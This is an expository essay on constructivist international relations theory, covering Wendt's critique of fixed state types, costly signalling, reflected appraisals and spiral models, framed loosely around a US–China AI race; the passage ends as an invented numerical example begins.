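# How Interaction Shapes State Intentions: The Constructivist Account and the US–China AI Race

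## State intentions and two ways of thinking about them

Constructivism is an approach to international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Constructivists hold that what states want and how they see each other depend largely on the ideas they share and how they have treated each other in the past. Accounts of constructivism usually start with the work of the American political scientist Alexander Wendt. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), he remarked that Americans see British missiles quite differently from Soviet ones. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), he wrote that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do. An analyst who only counted warheads would misjudge which of the two countries is the greater threat.

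Hardly anyone disputes the example. Wendt expected his opponents to accept it as observers of world politics, but he complained that their theories, which describe the international system by its material capabilities, cannot account for it. The disagreement is about what explains the difference. One view is that Americans may have learned from experience that Britain is one kind of state and the Soviet Union was another, in which case a government facing a rival has to find out what kind of state it is. The other is that decades of dealings may have made Britain a friend and the Soviet Union an enemy, partly because of how the United States acted. If so, a government's own words and actions help determine what its rival becomes, so it is reasonable to ask whether describing artificial intelligence as a race with China could help create the hostile China that the description assumes.

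### Anarchy, self-help and the security dilemma

In this field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce agreements, not disorder. Realists, who put power and self-interest at the centre of world politics, draw strong conclusions from anarchy. The most influential version of their argument is the "neorealism" of Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz described the structure of the international system by its anarchy and the distribution of capabilities among states. He left out a third element, the division of labour, because states all perform much the same functions. Since nobody will come to a state's rescue, each must practise "self-help", which means looking after its own security, or it will not survive.

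In his earlier book *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz argued that anarchy permits war because nothing in it prevents war, but that something else, such as a predatory government, still has to start one. By 1979, on Wendt's reading, Waltz seemed to hold that anarchy alone produces self-help and power politics. Wendt accepted that states today mostly live by self-help, but denied that anarchy explains it. Anarchy and the strength of each state are not enough to predict whether two states will be friends or enemies, or even whether they will recognise each other's sovereignty. Some states treat a neighbour's gain as their own loss, some are indifferent to it, and some come to regard the neighbour's security as part of their own. All of these relationships can exist without a world government, and the last is not self-help in any interesting sense.

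In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. This is the main reason for thinking that anarchy leads to trouble even among states that mean no harm. If one government buys missiles to deter an attack, its neighbour cannot be sure that deterrence is the purpose and buys missiles too. The first government then has evidence that it was right to worry. Yoder and Haynes (2020) point out in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that this dynamic depends on uncertainty, because neither state would need to compete if each knew that the other was benign. Wendt, with a different emphasis, defines a security dilemma as a social structure made up of the distrustful understandings on which both sides act.

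### Interest, intention and identity

A state's interests are what it wants, and its intentions are what it plans to do towards another state, given what it wants and believes. Wendt (1999), in *Social Theory of International Politics*, uses a formula from the philosophy of action, desire plus belief equals action, which implies that knowing a state's goals is not enough to predict what it will do. A state that wants only safety may still plan to strike first if it believes its neighbour is about to attack. The realist Sebastian Rosato, who defines intentions as plans about threatening or using force, likewise observes in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that a state seeking only security may pursue it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals.

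An identity is what a state understands itself to be. The most important kind here is the role identity, a state's understanding of what it is to a particular other state, such as an enemy, rival or friend. Unlike being mountainous or democratic, being an enemy requires another state. Wendt compares having a role identity to being a professor, which requires students.

Identities affect interests because, in Wendt's view, an actor cannot know what it wants until it knows who it is. He grants that any state needs physical survival, autonomy, economic well-being and a measure of collective self-esteem, whatever its neighbours are like. These needs limit a state's interests but leave much about them open. Survival requires fighting back when foreign troops invade, but it gives much less guidance about whether a neighbour's new laboratory is a danger.

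### Reading a rival's type

Most formal work on the security dilemma starts from the idea of a type. In game theory, a player's type is its fixed and private motives, which others can only try to infer. (Wendt uses "type identity" to mean something else, roughly a state's form of government.) The simplest models contain two types, a benign or security-seeking state and a hostile or predatory one. In the model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd that Yoder and Haynes tested in the laboratory, both types suffer equally if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but they differ in which outcome they most prefer.

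| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by defecting whatever the other side does. A benign state's best move depends on its trust, the probability *t* it assigns to the other being benign. If it expects benign states to cooperate and hostile ones to defect, its average payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting. Cooperation is therefore worth the risk only if *t* is at least one half. Two benign states that each put *t* at 40 percent will both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

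Rosato thinks states cannot learn each other's intentions, or at least not well enough to rely on what they learn. He argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they want to keep them secret. Aggressive states have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful ones may have reason to look tough. Arms reductions rarely go far enough to prove anything, and most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Even a correct judgment can become outdated when a new leader takes over. In a later book, Rosato re-examined famous cases in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, including the end of the Cold War, and found that they were still suspicious and manoeuvring for advantage.

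Reassurance theorists reply that states can send costly signals, actions that a benign state would be willing to take and a hostile one would not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Suppose that trust is one in four, too low for cooperation on the main issue, and that the two states start with a smaller issue. A hostile state might cooperate on it in order to cheat later, when more is at stake. With the payoffs above, it no longer gains from this pretence once the first issue is worth at least half as much as the main one. A benign state will risk cooperating as long as the first issue is worth no more than the main one. Between those limits, whether a state cooperates on the first issue reveals its type.

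For any trust level *t* below one half, the workable range for the first issue runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the value of the main one. The range never closes completely, which is why Kydd claims that benign states can always reassure each other, however distrustful they are at the start. But it narrows as trust falls. At a trust level of one in ten, it runs from 20 to 25 percent of the main stakes, and governments cannot set the stakes of their disputes that precisely. The laboratory results seem to fit this mixed picture. Yoder and Haynes found that signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but that benign players cooperated much less often than they should have, and that low initial trust was a bigger obstacle than the theory allows.

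Although they disagree, both camps start from a state's motives without explaining how interaction might shape them. In the model, a costly signal changes what others believe about a state but not the state's motives. Rosato does let intentions change, because leaders come and go and the balance of power shifts, but he treats such changes as further grounds for doubt and does not try to explain how a relationship might produce them. The missile example cannot decide between this view and Wendt's, since someone who believes states have types can say that Americans are confident of Britain's type and were never confident of the Soviet Union's.

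### The constructivist alternative

Constructivists try to explain the motives that the other theories assume. They argue that states learn what they are to each other by interacting, and that much of what they want follows from this. Wendt therefore rejects the idea that states come in fixed types. A hostile relationship consists of understandings that both states share and know they share, and it lasts as long as both keep acting on them. This does not imply that states are nicer than realists suppose. Wendt compares the approach to game theory, which applies equally to conflict and cooperation, and he notes that a war no more refutes constructivism than a peace refutes realism.

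The ideas came from sociology and social psychology. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose *Mind, Self, and Society* appeared in 1934, argued that people acquire a sense of self by learning to see themselves as others see them. Herbert Blumer, the sociologist who named this school "symbolic interactionism", reduced part of it to the rule that people act towards things, including other people, on the basis of what those things mean to them. Wendt's remark about missiles applies Blumer's rule. In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann added an account of how shared understandings become institutions, which people then experience as external facts even though the institutions exist only because people keep acting on those understandings.

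Ruggie (1998), in *What Makes the World Hang Together?*, distinguishes "social facts", like money and sovereignty, which are real but depend on human agreement, from "brute facts", like mountains and bombs, which don't depend on it. He traces the interest in social facts to the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Max Weber, who both denied that self-interest alone could hold a society together. He also acknowledges that by 1998 constructivists had a perspective and a growing body of case studies, but not yet a fully worked-out theory.

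Nicholas Onuf brought the word "constructivism" into international relations in *World of Our Making* (1989), and Wendt took it from him for the 1992 article. The timing helped, because the Cold War was ending and theories built on anarchy and the balance of power had trouble explaining why. Wendt's 1999 book set out the position at length, in what he called a moderate form that accepts the ordinary standards of science. He admitted in the book that world politics is a hard case for constructivism. It is not very controversial that society shapes people, since they grow up among other people, but states are far more self-contained. Domestic politics often drives their foreign policy, and a few have had so little contact with the outside world that it can hardly have formed them.

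### In what sense a state can intend anything

Both ways of thinking attribute wants, beliefs and plans to states, although a state is an organisation of many thousands or millions of people. Wendt addressed this in a 1992 footnote. He observed that everyone in the field talks this way, and that the people who make up states do treat one another's states as having interests and fears. He called the analogy between states and people "merely suggestive".

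By 1999 Wendt was defending the blunter claim that "states are people too". Anyone who, on 21 June 1941, attributed to the German state an intention to invade the Soviet Union the next day would have known roughly what millions of people were about to do. Wendt thinks it would be a miracle if a concept that predicts so well referred to nothing real. In his account, an organisation can have intentions when its members share an idea of it as a single body with a past and take for granted a chain of command that settles what it will do. They must also accept rules by which an individual's act counts as the act of the whole, so that a soldier who kills an enemy in battle does so on behalf of the state. Members can disagree with a policy as long as they accept an obligation to carry it out.

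The main doubt is that all this is shorthand. Most scholars, if pressed, will say that states are only "as if" persons, and that a state's intention is really a pattern in the intentions of its officials, soldiers and citizens. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, gathers five objections to this reduction from the philosophical literature:

- One cannot describe the individuals concerned without mentioning the group, since being a citizen already presupposes a state.
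- A group can intend something that none of its members personally intends, for instance when they follow a voting rule or wish to avoid a quarrel.
- A group's intention can survive a complete change of membership.
- No individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone.
- People can only intend what they control, and no individual controls what the group does.

Some scholars, including Colin Wight, whom Wendt is answering, agree that a state is more than its members but think that its intentions are only those of its members.

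The 1941 example is weaker than it looks, because we could have predicted the same thing from "Hitler has given the order and the army will obey", without appealing to a state's mind. Continuity seems a better argument, since governments inherit alliances, war plans and enemies from people long dead and carry on with them. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, questions whether any actual state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes. According to a sceptical article on Chinese nationalism, *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, theorists often avoid the metaphysics and defend treating states as persons by pointing to the results, as Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions in economics.

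Wendt concedes that the analogy between states and people has limits, because states are less unified and one ministry may not know what another is doing. But he thinks states may be easier to read than people, because they publish organisation charts and argue about policy in public, with North Korea one of the few exceptions. Rosato holds nearly the opposite view. The two may be looking at different things, since a country's general attitude to a rival is harder to hide than its plans for a particular crisis.

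The "as if" reading is probably enough for predicting behaviour, because governments make plans, later officials inherit them, and other governments respond to them as the plans of a state. The constructivist account of change requires more. Mead described a process within one person, who notices how others see him and revises his view of himself. In a state, the diplomat who receives a slight, the public that resents it and the officials who rewrite the strategy are different people, so the account must also explain how they are connected.

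## How first contact produces expectations

In the 1992 article, Wendt began his account of how states form expectations with two imagined actors meeting for the first time. He called them Ego and Alter, sociologists' usual names for oneself and the other party. Each wants to survive and has some material capabilities. Neither has an inborn or domestic drive towards power, glory or conquest, and neither has ever harmed or frightened the other. Like Waltz, Wendt left out human nature and domestic politics for the moment to isolate what anarchy does by itself.

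*Constructivism and 'First Encounters'* (Ringmar 2020) gives a historical example of this situation: the first contacts between Spanish conquistadors and the native peoples of the New World. Wendt remarked in a footnote that a systematic study of such meetings would be interesting, but he did not attempt one, so his account is based on reasoning rather than historical research.

### The four scenes

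The 1999 book divides the meeting into four scenes. In the first, Ego acts. It might advance, retreat, brandish its weapons, lay them down or attack. Ego knows what it meant by this, but Alter does not.

In the second scene, Alter tries to work out what Ego intends, and above all whether Ego is a threat. Alter judges partly from the physical features of Ego's gesture, such as the direction of movement, numbers, noise and any immediate damage, some of which Ego can stage. Alter also considers what it would mean by the same gesture. A state that would mass troops on a border only to invade will probably assume that a neighbour massing troops intends to invade.

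In the third scene, Alter acts on its reading and so sends its own signal. In the fourth, Ego interprets Alter's response and prepares its next move. If neither has killed the other, the cycle starts again.

Wendt's example is a visit by aliens. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as enemies. If they came in a single ship with what sounded like a message of peace, people would feel reassured and would probably try to reassure them in return, although the aliens might misunderstand.

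Asking "what would I mean by that?" works best when the two sides are alike. Mercer (1995) notes in *Anarchy and identity* that Mead, whose analysis of gestures Wendt was using, thought initial communication with Martians would be impossible. In the example, a lone ship with a message would be much harder to interpret than the destruction of a city. Human societies are far less foreign to each other than humans and Martians would be, but Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, was troubled that Wendt's hypotheses about how states come to identify with one another take little or no account of cultural diversity.

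One round of this produces only a guess, but repetition makes it firmer, because each exchange rewards some ideas about the other side and discourages others. Suppose Ego's ships approach Alter's coast and turn back at the same line ten times. The eleventh time, Alter may not alert its coast guard, and Ego may come to rely on that. Berger and Luckmann called the result "reciprocal typifications", meaning each side has a settled idea of what sort of actor the other is. Beliefs that each first held privately have become, at least partly, shared meanings. Wendt points out that enemies learn to see themselves as the other sees them as much as friends do.

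### Taking a role and casting the other

In Kydd's model of costly signals, a first move is evidence about what kind of state made it. Wendt accepts that actors revise their beliefs this way, but he thinks the first state's move is also its proposal for what relationship the two will have.

The proposal has two parts, role-taking and altercasting. Role-taking is Ego's choice of who to be in the encounter, such as a conqueror, an explorer, a trader or a missionary. The choice is wide in a first encounter, but existing understandings usually narrow it. Wendt observes that he could in theory walk into his own classroom in the role of an opera singer, but that doing so would have bad consequences for him. Altercasting means treating another actor as if it already had a certain role, and so pushing it towards that role. A trader needs someone to trade with, a missionary needs a possible convert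 and a conqueror needs somebody to conquer, so by choosing its own role Ego implicitly chooses one for Alter. Altercasting can happen without a plan, but governments can also use it as a deliberate policy.

Each side uses these roles to build a "definition of the situation", its understanding of what is going on and what the meeting is for. In daily life people usually share a definition already, as a shopper and a cashier do at a checkout line. Ego and Alter do not, and their definitions may clash. Wendt notes that a definition can explain what an actor does even if it is inaccurate, though its accuracy affects the outcome. If a fleet comes to trade and the coastal state thinks it has come to invade, each may act sensibly given its own definition and the two may still end up in a battle.

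So far Alter has learned only what to expect and how to respond. Wendt makes the more ambitious claim that Alter may also come to see itself as Ego sees it, and want different things as a result.

### Whose definition prevails

Each side tries to get the other to accept its definition of the situation by rewarding behaviour that fits it and punishing behaviour that does not. The side with more to offer or threaten therefore has an advantage. Suppose Ego treats Alter as a subject people, but Alter regards itself as an equal. If Alter is weak, it suffers badly for ignoring the evidence of how Ego sees it, while Ego can ignore Alter's protests with little consequence. Wendt borrows the political scientist Karl Deutsch's definition of power as "the ability to afford not to learn".

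What counts as power depends on what the two states are trying to do. Nuclear weapons may be of little help to a state that wants to be accepted as a trading partner. When one side has more of the relevant kind of power, Wendt thinks their shared expectations will move towards the view that side started with. That view may still be wrong, and a powerful state could presumably misjudge a weaker one for a long time, because its mistakes do it less harm.

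Suganami also complains that Wendt's hypotheses about how states come to identify with each other largely leave out inequality of power. That seems fair, since Wendt builds little on the idea, though power does have a definite place in the four scenes. Wendt says less about two parties of roughly equal strength, neither of which can make the other give way.

### Whether prudence requires assuming the worst

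Realists would probably advise both actors to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that a fatal mistake is always possible, even among fellow citizens, and that society could not exist if people acted only on worst-case possibilities. In his view, people act on probabilities, which they judge from what others do, so anarchy gives Alter no reason to think Ego dangerous before Ego's first gesture.

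A realist can answer that fellow citizens have a police force. In the alien example, Wendt grants that people would be "highly alert", and one of his reasons for not shooting first is that it might make an immediate enemy of a dangerous adversary. This is prudent, but it assumes the danger is serious, which makes the example less reassuring than it looks. Having no basis for a probability is also no reason for optimism, and Alter still has to act. The example shows, however, that fear of the worst does not dictate a single policy, because a frightened state may have good reason not to attack first.

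The amount of suspicion that would justify a first strike depends on what the strike achieves. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, studied this with 176 Japanese students, who played anonymously in pairs. Each player had 1,000 yen and 30 seconds to decide whether to press a button. If neither pressed, both kept their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the other player 500 yen and left them unable to retaliate. About 19 percent of players pressed.

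Fear seems to explain most such attacks. In an earlier version of the game, which Simunovic and colleagues ran in 2013, players had 1,500 yen each and an attack cost the victim 1,000. Almost half the players attacked when both had a working button. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, one person in 26 attacked.

If the two players are equally fast and the other player presses with probability *q*, pressing in the 2017 game earns 900 − 200*q* yen on average and waiting earns 1,000 − 500*q*, so pressing earns more only if *q* is above one third. With the 2013 stakes, the threshold falls to about 18 percent. Far fewer than a third of the 2017 players attacked, so the attackers would have done better on average to wait. In 2013, almost half of the players attacked, so striking first was better on average.

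These results partly support each side. As Wendt would expect, four out of five players in the later game did not treat a stranger as an enemy. But when a player loses little by striking first and the strike disarms the victim, a modest suspicion is enough to justify it, and people who bear each other no malice harm each other. The game is also harsher than most first encounters, because the only gesture a player can make is to attack, whereas Wendt's Ego can lay down its arms and wait to see what happens.

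It is unclear how far this carries over from individuals to states. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had three-person groups play as well as individuals. They found that the attack rate was highest when a group faced a single person, though they had predicted that people would attack most when facing a group.

### The predator argument

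Realists argue that a single suspicious or greedy state may be enough to push all states into self-help. If one state, for whatever reason, sets out to conquer its neighbours, they must arm or be conquered, and soon all of them rely on themselves for security. Wendt finds this argument compelling because it assumes so little.

Wendt first replies that a possible predator is different from an actual one. Predators may be very rare, and the mere possibility of one does not force states to prepare in advance. But a government that needs years to build an army may not be able to wait until a predator appears. Wendt's second point, that a predator's effect depends on how the other states already regard each other, is stronger.

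If there are only two states, the victim of a predatory state must look after itself. Among many states, much depends on how they already relate to each other when the predator appears. States that have only just met will defend themselves separately at first, then together once they see a common threat. If they already distrust each other deeply, they will struggle to form an alliance and may fall out as soon as the danger has passed. If each already treats the others' security as its own, they will help the victim even when they are not threatened themselves, and power politics will return only if the predator is too strong for all of them combined. Writing just after the Cold War, Wendt applied this to NATO. He thought the loss of the Soviet threat need not revive old fears among its members, provided they had other reasons to identify with each other's security.

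Wendt also considers that predation may come entirely from within a state, through human nature or domestic politics. He compares this to a genetic trait. Other states cannot change such a predator by treating it differently, so they have to keep competing until someone defeats it or it changes from inside. He thinks it more likely that predation is at least partly learned, for instance by a state that others have victimised. If so, appeasement or assurances that others will respect its security needs might help to change the predator.

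The two diagnoses call for nearly opposite policies, and a government watching an aggressive neighbour may be unable to tell which one applies. Wendt's examples of learned predation are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The German case is awkward for his account because Britain and France tried appeasement at Munich in 1938, and Hitler occupied Prague less than six months later. A defender of Wendt could say that the victimisation dated from 1919 and that appeasement came too late. But learning from earlier predators cannot explain the first predatory state, so at least some aggression must have begun inside a state.

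In 1999 Wendt went further and conceded that when states first form a system, no institutions restrain them, and those that are aggressive for domestic reasons will tend to prosper at the expense of the rest. Other states may copy them before facing any danger themselves. He therefore expected early anarchies to move towards self-help, and he cited Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, against about 200 in the late twentieth century. Wendt supposed that many of the units that disappeared had been worse at power politics. He thought this applied largely to the distant past, because states have rarely ceased to exist since the mid-seventeenth century and an unaggressive state can now survive.

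He conceded this partly because of social identity theory, psychological research which finds that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Mercer had used the theory to argue that relations between states are inherently competitive, whatever their history. Wendt accepted that states may be predisposed to self-interest, but replied that favouring one's own group is different from attacking another, and that two groups can come to see themselves as one. The 2017 experiment supports him on the first point. Mifune and colleagues sorted their players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The players identified a little more with their own group, yet attacked insiders and outsiders at exactly the same rate.

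### Selves that exist before the meeting

Wendt (1992) described Ego and Alter as having the equivalent of a body and a wish to survive, but no idea of who they are. He argued that the wish to survive does not make them selfish, because what survival requires depends on how they get on with others. E-IR's *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* recounts Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney's objection, in *Knowing Encounters* (1995), that nobody arrives at a first meeting in this condition. They argued that something must make Ego and Alter interested in each other, and that Wendt had in effect supplied a motive, self-protection, that does not come from their interaction. Real societies also bring images of themselves and of strangers, drawn from their myths, texts and traditions, and some of these images allow people to treat a stranger as a thing. Inayatullah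 and Blaney wanted research to begin with such images rather than with the first gesture.

By 1999 Wendt agreed that Ego and Alter are "not blank slates". They bring basic needs, but because all states share them, these needs cannot explain why some relationships turn out better than others. They also bring ideas about who they are, which give them their starting roles. Wendt assumed each had formed these ideas in earlier dealings with other parties, and he took them as given to keep the model simple.

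The concession is large because if Ego's existing ideas decide its first gesture, and Alter's decide how Alter reads it, those ideas may settle much of the outcome before the two meet. Tracing the ideas to earlier encounters only raises the same question about those encounters, and some of the ideas surely came from domestic life. Wendt can still say that the opening roles are tentative and that the other side's behaviour can change them, but his thought experiment cannot establish how tentative they are.

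Some evidence suggests that images formed before contact affect the first move. In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had American, Chinese and Japanese students play a version of the button game in which the victim of an attack lost everything. The players knew only their partners' nationality. Chinese students attacked Americans 12 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and attacked Japanese 20 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese. American students treated all three nationalities alike.

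The students had described their views of relations between the countries a week earlier. Chinese students who thought military conflict was more likely were more willing to attack foreigners, as were Japanese students who saw relations as more competitive. In all three countries, the more attacks people expected from foreigners, the more likely they were to attack. But most attackers mainly wanted to be safe, and they switched when the researchers offered a different button that protected them at the same small cost to both players.

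Those results are correlations, but Jing and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 127 American adults, who first watched real CNN interviews about US–China economic ties. A more positive interview reduced attacks on Chinese partners but not on Japanese ones. A more negative interview made viewers angrier about China's rise, which led to more attacks on Chinese partners. The stakes were a few dollars, a poor stand-in for national survival, and the study did not test how long the effect lasts. Still, what viewers had just heard about China changed their first move towards a Chinese partner, even though they had learned nothing about that particular person.

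## How treatment by others can change what a state wants

The claim that one state's treatment of another can change what the other wants depends on a mechanism Wendt takes from Mead's followers in sociology. They call it "reflected appraisals" or "mirroring", and it means that actors come to see themselves as they think important others see them. A state that others treat as an enemy tends to start seeing itself as their enemy, and it takes on an enemy's interests along with the role.

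### Reflected appraisals

Wendt illustrates the process with two states, Ego and Alter, that teach each other to be selfish. Ego first treats Alter as something to use, and considers Alter's security only where it affects its own plans. Alter infers from this behaviour that Ego thinks Alter has no rights. Alter still needs to survive, so it starts to look after only itself and ignores Ego's needs in return. After enough of these exchanges, both states know that they are enemies, and each knows that the other knows.

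For treatment by others to change what a state wants, each side must be able to see itself from the other's standpoint. This ability is different from sympathy. Even a general planning an ambush has to imagine how the road will look to the approaching column. Mead used "Me" for the view of oneself that a person forms in this way, and "I" for the part of the self that thinks and chooses. Wendt argues that other people's ideas can motivate an actor only once those ideas have become part of how it sees itself.

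Several things limit the effect. Alter responds to what it thinks Ego believes, which may not be what Ego believes. It will care more about the opinion of a powerful state, or one it depends on, than about the opinions of other states. It will resist an identity that conflicts with its basic needs. A new self-image may also apply to only one relationship. In Wendt's example, Germany's attitude to Brazil can't be inferred from its concern for France's security.

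The story about selfishness does not fit the mirroring principle very well. If Alter adopted Ego's view of it, Alter would see itself as an object without rights and would presumably submit. Instead it rejects that view and copies Ego's attitude, which looks more like self-defence. Mirroring describes enmity better, because "you are my enemy" and "I am your enemy" express much the same idea from two sides. Even then, a state might reach the same conclusion just by noticing that it was in danger.

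### Simple and complex learning

To describe the kind of change he has in mind, Wendt borrows the political scientist Joseph Nye's distinction between simple and complex learning. Simple learning changes a state's beliefs and tactics, while complex learning also changes its identity and interests. Suppose a government that wants secure oil supplies discovers that a neighbour could blockade its ports, and builds a navy. This is simple learning, because the government still wants the same thing. If years of blockade scares lead it to want the neighbour to be weak, even if that leaves its own country less safe and its oil supplies less secure, its learning has become complex.

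Most formal theories of cooperation involve only simple learning. In Robert Axelrod's model, players who meet repeatedly discover that cooperation benefits them, so they change their behaviour but still want the same things. Wendt accepts that this happens, but he objects to assuming in advance that interaction never changes what states want.

It is hard for outside observers to tell the two kinds of learning apart. A government may want its rival weakened only as a means to its own safety, in which case it has changed its strategy but kept its aims. Wendt also suggests that actors may adjust to each other's expectations for instrumental reasons at first and come to accept them more deeply later. A policy could therefore begin as simple learning and become complex learning without any visible change.

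Wendt also concedes in a footnote that there are important doubts about applying theories of learning to organisations such as states. One difficulty is that a state's aims can change without anyone in it changing their mind. If harsh treatment from abroad discredits the politicians who favoured compromise, their opponents may take power and pursue aims they have always held. The treatment would then have changed what the state wants without changing how anyone sees themselves.

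### The argument against fixed types

Wendt's case against the fixed types of game theory runs roughly as follows.

1. States learn from interaction, and part of what they learn is how they look to each other. Game theorists and sociologists of Mead's school agree on this.
2. Whether learning changes what states want is a question of fact. Game theorists usually settle it by assumption, because they hold motives constant.
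3. Motives that stay the same also need an explanation, since repeated interaction may be what keeps them the same.
4. Anyone who speaks of a state's type assumes that what the state is does not depend on what others think it is. Their beliefs may be right or wrong, but they play no part in making it what it is.
5. A role identity does depend on what others think. It is the meaning a state gives itself when it looks at itself from another's standpoint, and it needs the other's confirmation.
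6. Who a state is in a particular relationship therefore depends partly on who the other state thinks it is.

Wendt illustrates the fifth step with a woman called Smith, who can call herself the President but cannot be the President unless other people share the idea. He makes the same complaint about research on how governments misjudge one another, which he thinks also treats the thing perceived as independent of the perception. He still accepts game theory as a special case of his own approach, useful where identities and interests do not change.

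The last three steps weaken the idea of types less than they seem to, because Kydd's types are orders of preference rather than roles. Smith can want to be President without other people's recognition, even though she needs it to hold the office. Likewise, a government can want its neighbour's coalfields before the neighbour suspects anything. Evidence that states' preferences change in response to how others treat them would threaten the theory of fixed types, but the second step establishes only that we should look for it.

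Davide Fiammenghi is much harsher in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong* (2018). He thinks it trivially true that states become enemies by interacting, since he sees no other way they could. He also argues that states typically don't get their domestic identities from one another. The United States, for example, did not become communist by dealing with the Soviet Union. Wendt admits this, which is why his argument concerns roles. Fiammenghi adds that two enemies who fear each other share a way of thinking, but need not share any norms or values.

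The charge of triviality seems right about the fifth and sixth steps, since everyone agrees that an enemy must be someone's enemy. But the claim that how others treat a state changes its aims is not trivial, because it could easily be false. Two states could fight for ten years and still want exactly what they wanted at the start.

### Causal and constitutive claims

Wendt therefore distinguishes two claims. The causal claim is that being treated as an enemy changes what a state wants over time. A cause must exist independently of its effect and come before it. The constitutive claim is about what being an enemy consists in. To be another state's enemy is partly to be regarded as one by that state, just as to be a master is partly to have a slave. Because no one can be a master without a slave, the relationship is part of being a master rather than an earlier cause of it.

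The same relationship can both cause an action and determine what that action counts as. In his example, slavery causes slaves to rebel when a master becomes too abusive, and it also makes their protest count as a rebellion, because it defines them as the master's property.

Wendt's example from world politics is a strong state that gives weaker ones military aid, forbids them to ally with other great powers and intervenes in their domestic affairs. Suppose it does this in two international systems, believing in both that it has every right to. In one system the weaker states accept that right, so the strong state is a hegemon and its actions count as assistance. In the other they do not, so it is a bully and its actions count as interference. Wendt says that whether the United States "intervened" in Haiti in the 1990s or committed aggression against it likewise depends on what the community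 of states accepts.

Each claim requires different evidence. To find out whether one state is another's enemy in the constitutive sense, a researcher would look at laws, treaties, official strategies and speeches, and at how officials classify foreign countries. A law that names a country as an adversary is very good evidence of that country's role but almost no evidence of what that country wants. Wendt insists that researchers should test constitutive claims against public evidence, as they would any other claim, and thinks his fellow theorists have paid too little attention to what evidence would count against their own constitutive claims.

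To show that treatment by others changed what a government wanted, a researcher would have to know what it wanted before and after, preferably from internal documents such as cabinet minutes and war plans. Comparing similar states that were treated differently would also help. Where no such comparison is possible, the researcher can use the documents to trace whether a particular slight or threat led to a particular decision, a method political scientists call process tracing.

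Even a well-documented change in a state's aims might have a cause other than how others treated it. Wendt says that states also acquire identities by imitating states that seem successful. A government might become expansionist because conquest had worked for others, even if its neighbours had treated it well. The experiment in which American adults watched CNN interviews before playing with Chinese partners avoids this kind of problem, because the interviews were assigned at random. But it measured individuals' anger and first moves shortly afterwards, which are very different from a government's lasting aims.

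The causal claim matters more than the other for predicting what a rival will do. Wendt illustrates why by imagining an isolated people who meet an anthropologist for the first time and blame demons for her failure to follow their customs. Their belief explains how they treat her, but not why she behaves as she does. Similarly, a government's belief that another government is its enemy explains its own policy, but it explains the other government's policy only if it affects what that government thinks or wants.

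### Three explanations of the same arms build-up

Suppose a rival doubles its missile force after several tense years. A government might conclude that the rival was predatory all along and has now shown it. The rival might instead have the same aims as before but be more frightened. It might also have become hostile during those years, partly because of how others treated it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis is the main source for the second explanation, known as the spiral model. In *War and Misperception* (1988), he describes states that exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences, and that try to prevent war with threats when conciliation would work better. Jervis associated this model with the First World War and contrasted it with one based on the Second, in which aggressors underestimate how willing other states are to fight. A government that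 applies the wrong model may make matters worse, because threats intensify a spiral and concessions may encourage an aggressor.

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of. He defines it as any conflict that feeds itself, and separates three kinds by their causes:

- A state may know that its defences threaten others but see no other way to be safe. Nobody has misunderstood anything, and Van Evera calls this kind a tragedy.
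- A state may wrongly believe that threats make others give way. When the rival hardens instead, the state decides that it was too mild and threatens more. He names Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay among those who held such beliefs.
- A state may injure another's interests without noticing. In 1950, American forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu river because their government had not realised that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. States that make this mistake regard the hostility they meet as unprovoked.

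He prefers to keep the term "spiral model" for conflicts that rest on mistakes and to call the tragic ones "security dilemma" conflicts. To remedy the mistakes, he says governments should learn that states resist threats more often than they submit to them, and should study their own past conduct without flattering themselves.

None of these spirals requires a change in anyone's basic aims, although Van Evera's third kind comes close. He thinks the interests governments overlook include grievances caused by their own past actions. If a state wants redress or revenge for an injury, the injury gave it a new aim. Real conflicts are likely to involve both fear and grievance, so the second and third explanations can both be partly true.

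Fiammenghi's reading of Waltz offers a purer case of constant aims. States with different identities face similar pressures, which can make them all behave as if they were selfish. A state may ally with another whose ideology it detests because a third state threatens them both, changing its behaviour a good deal while keeping the same values.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented only to show how the explanations differ. Country A has been arming and making threats, and it now sees Country B building up its own forces.

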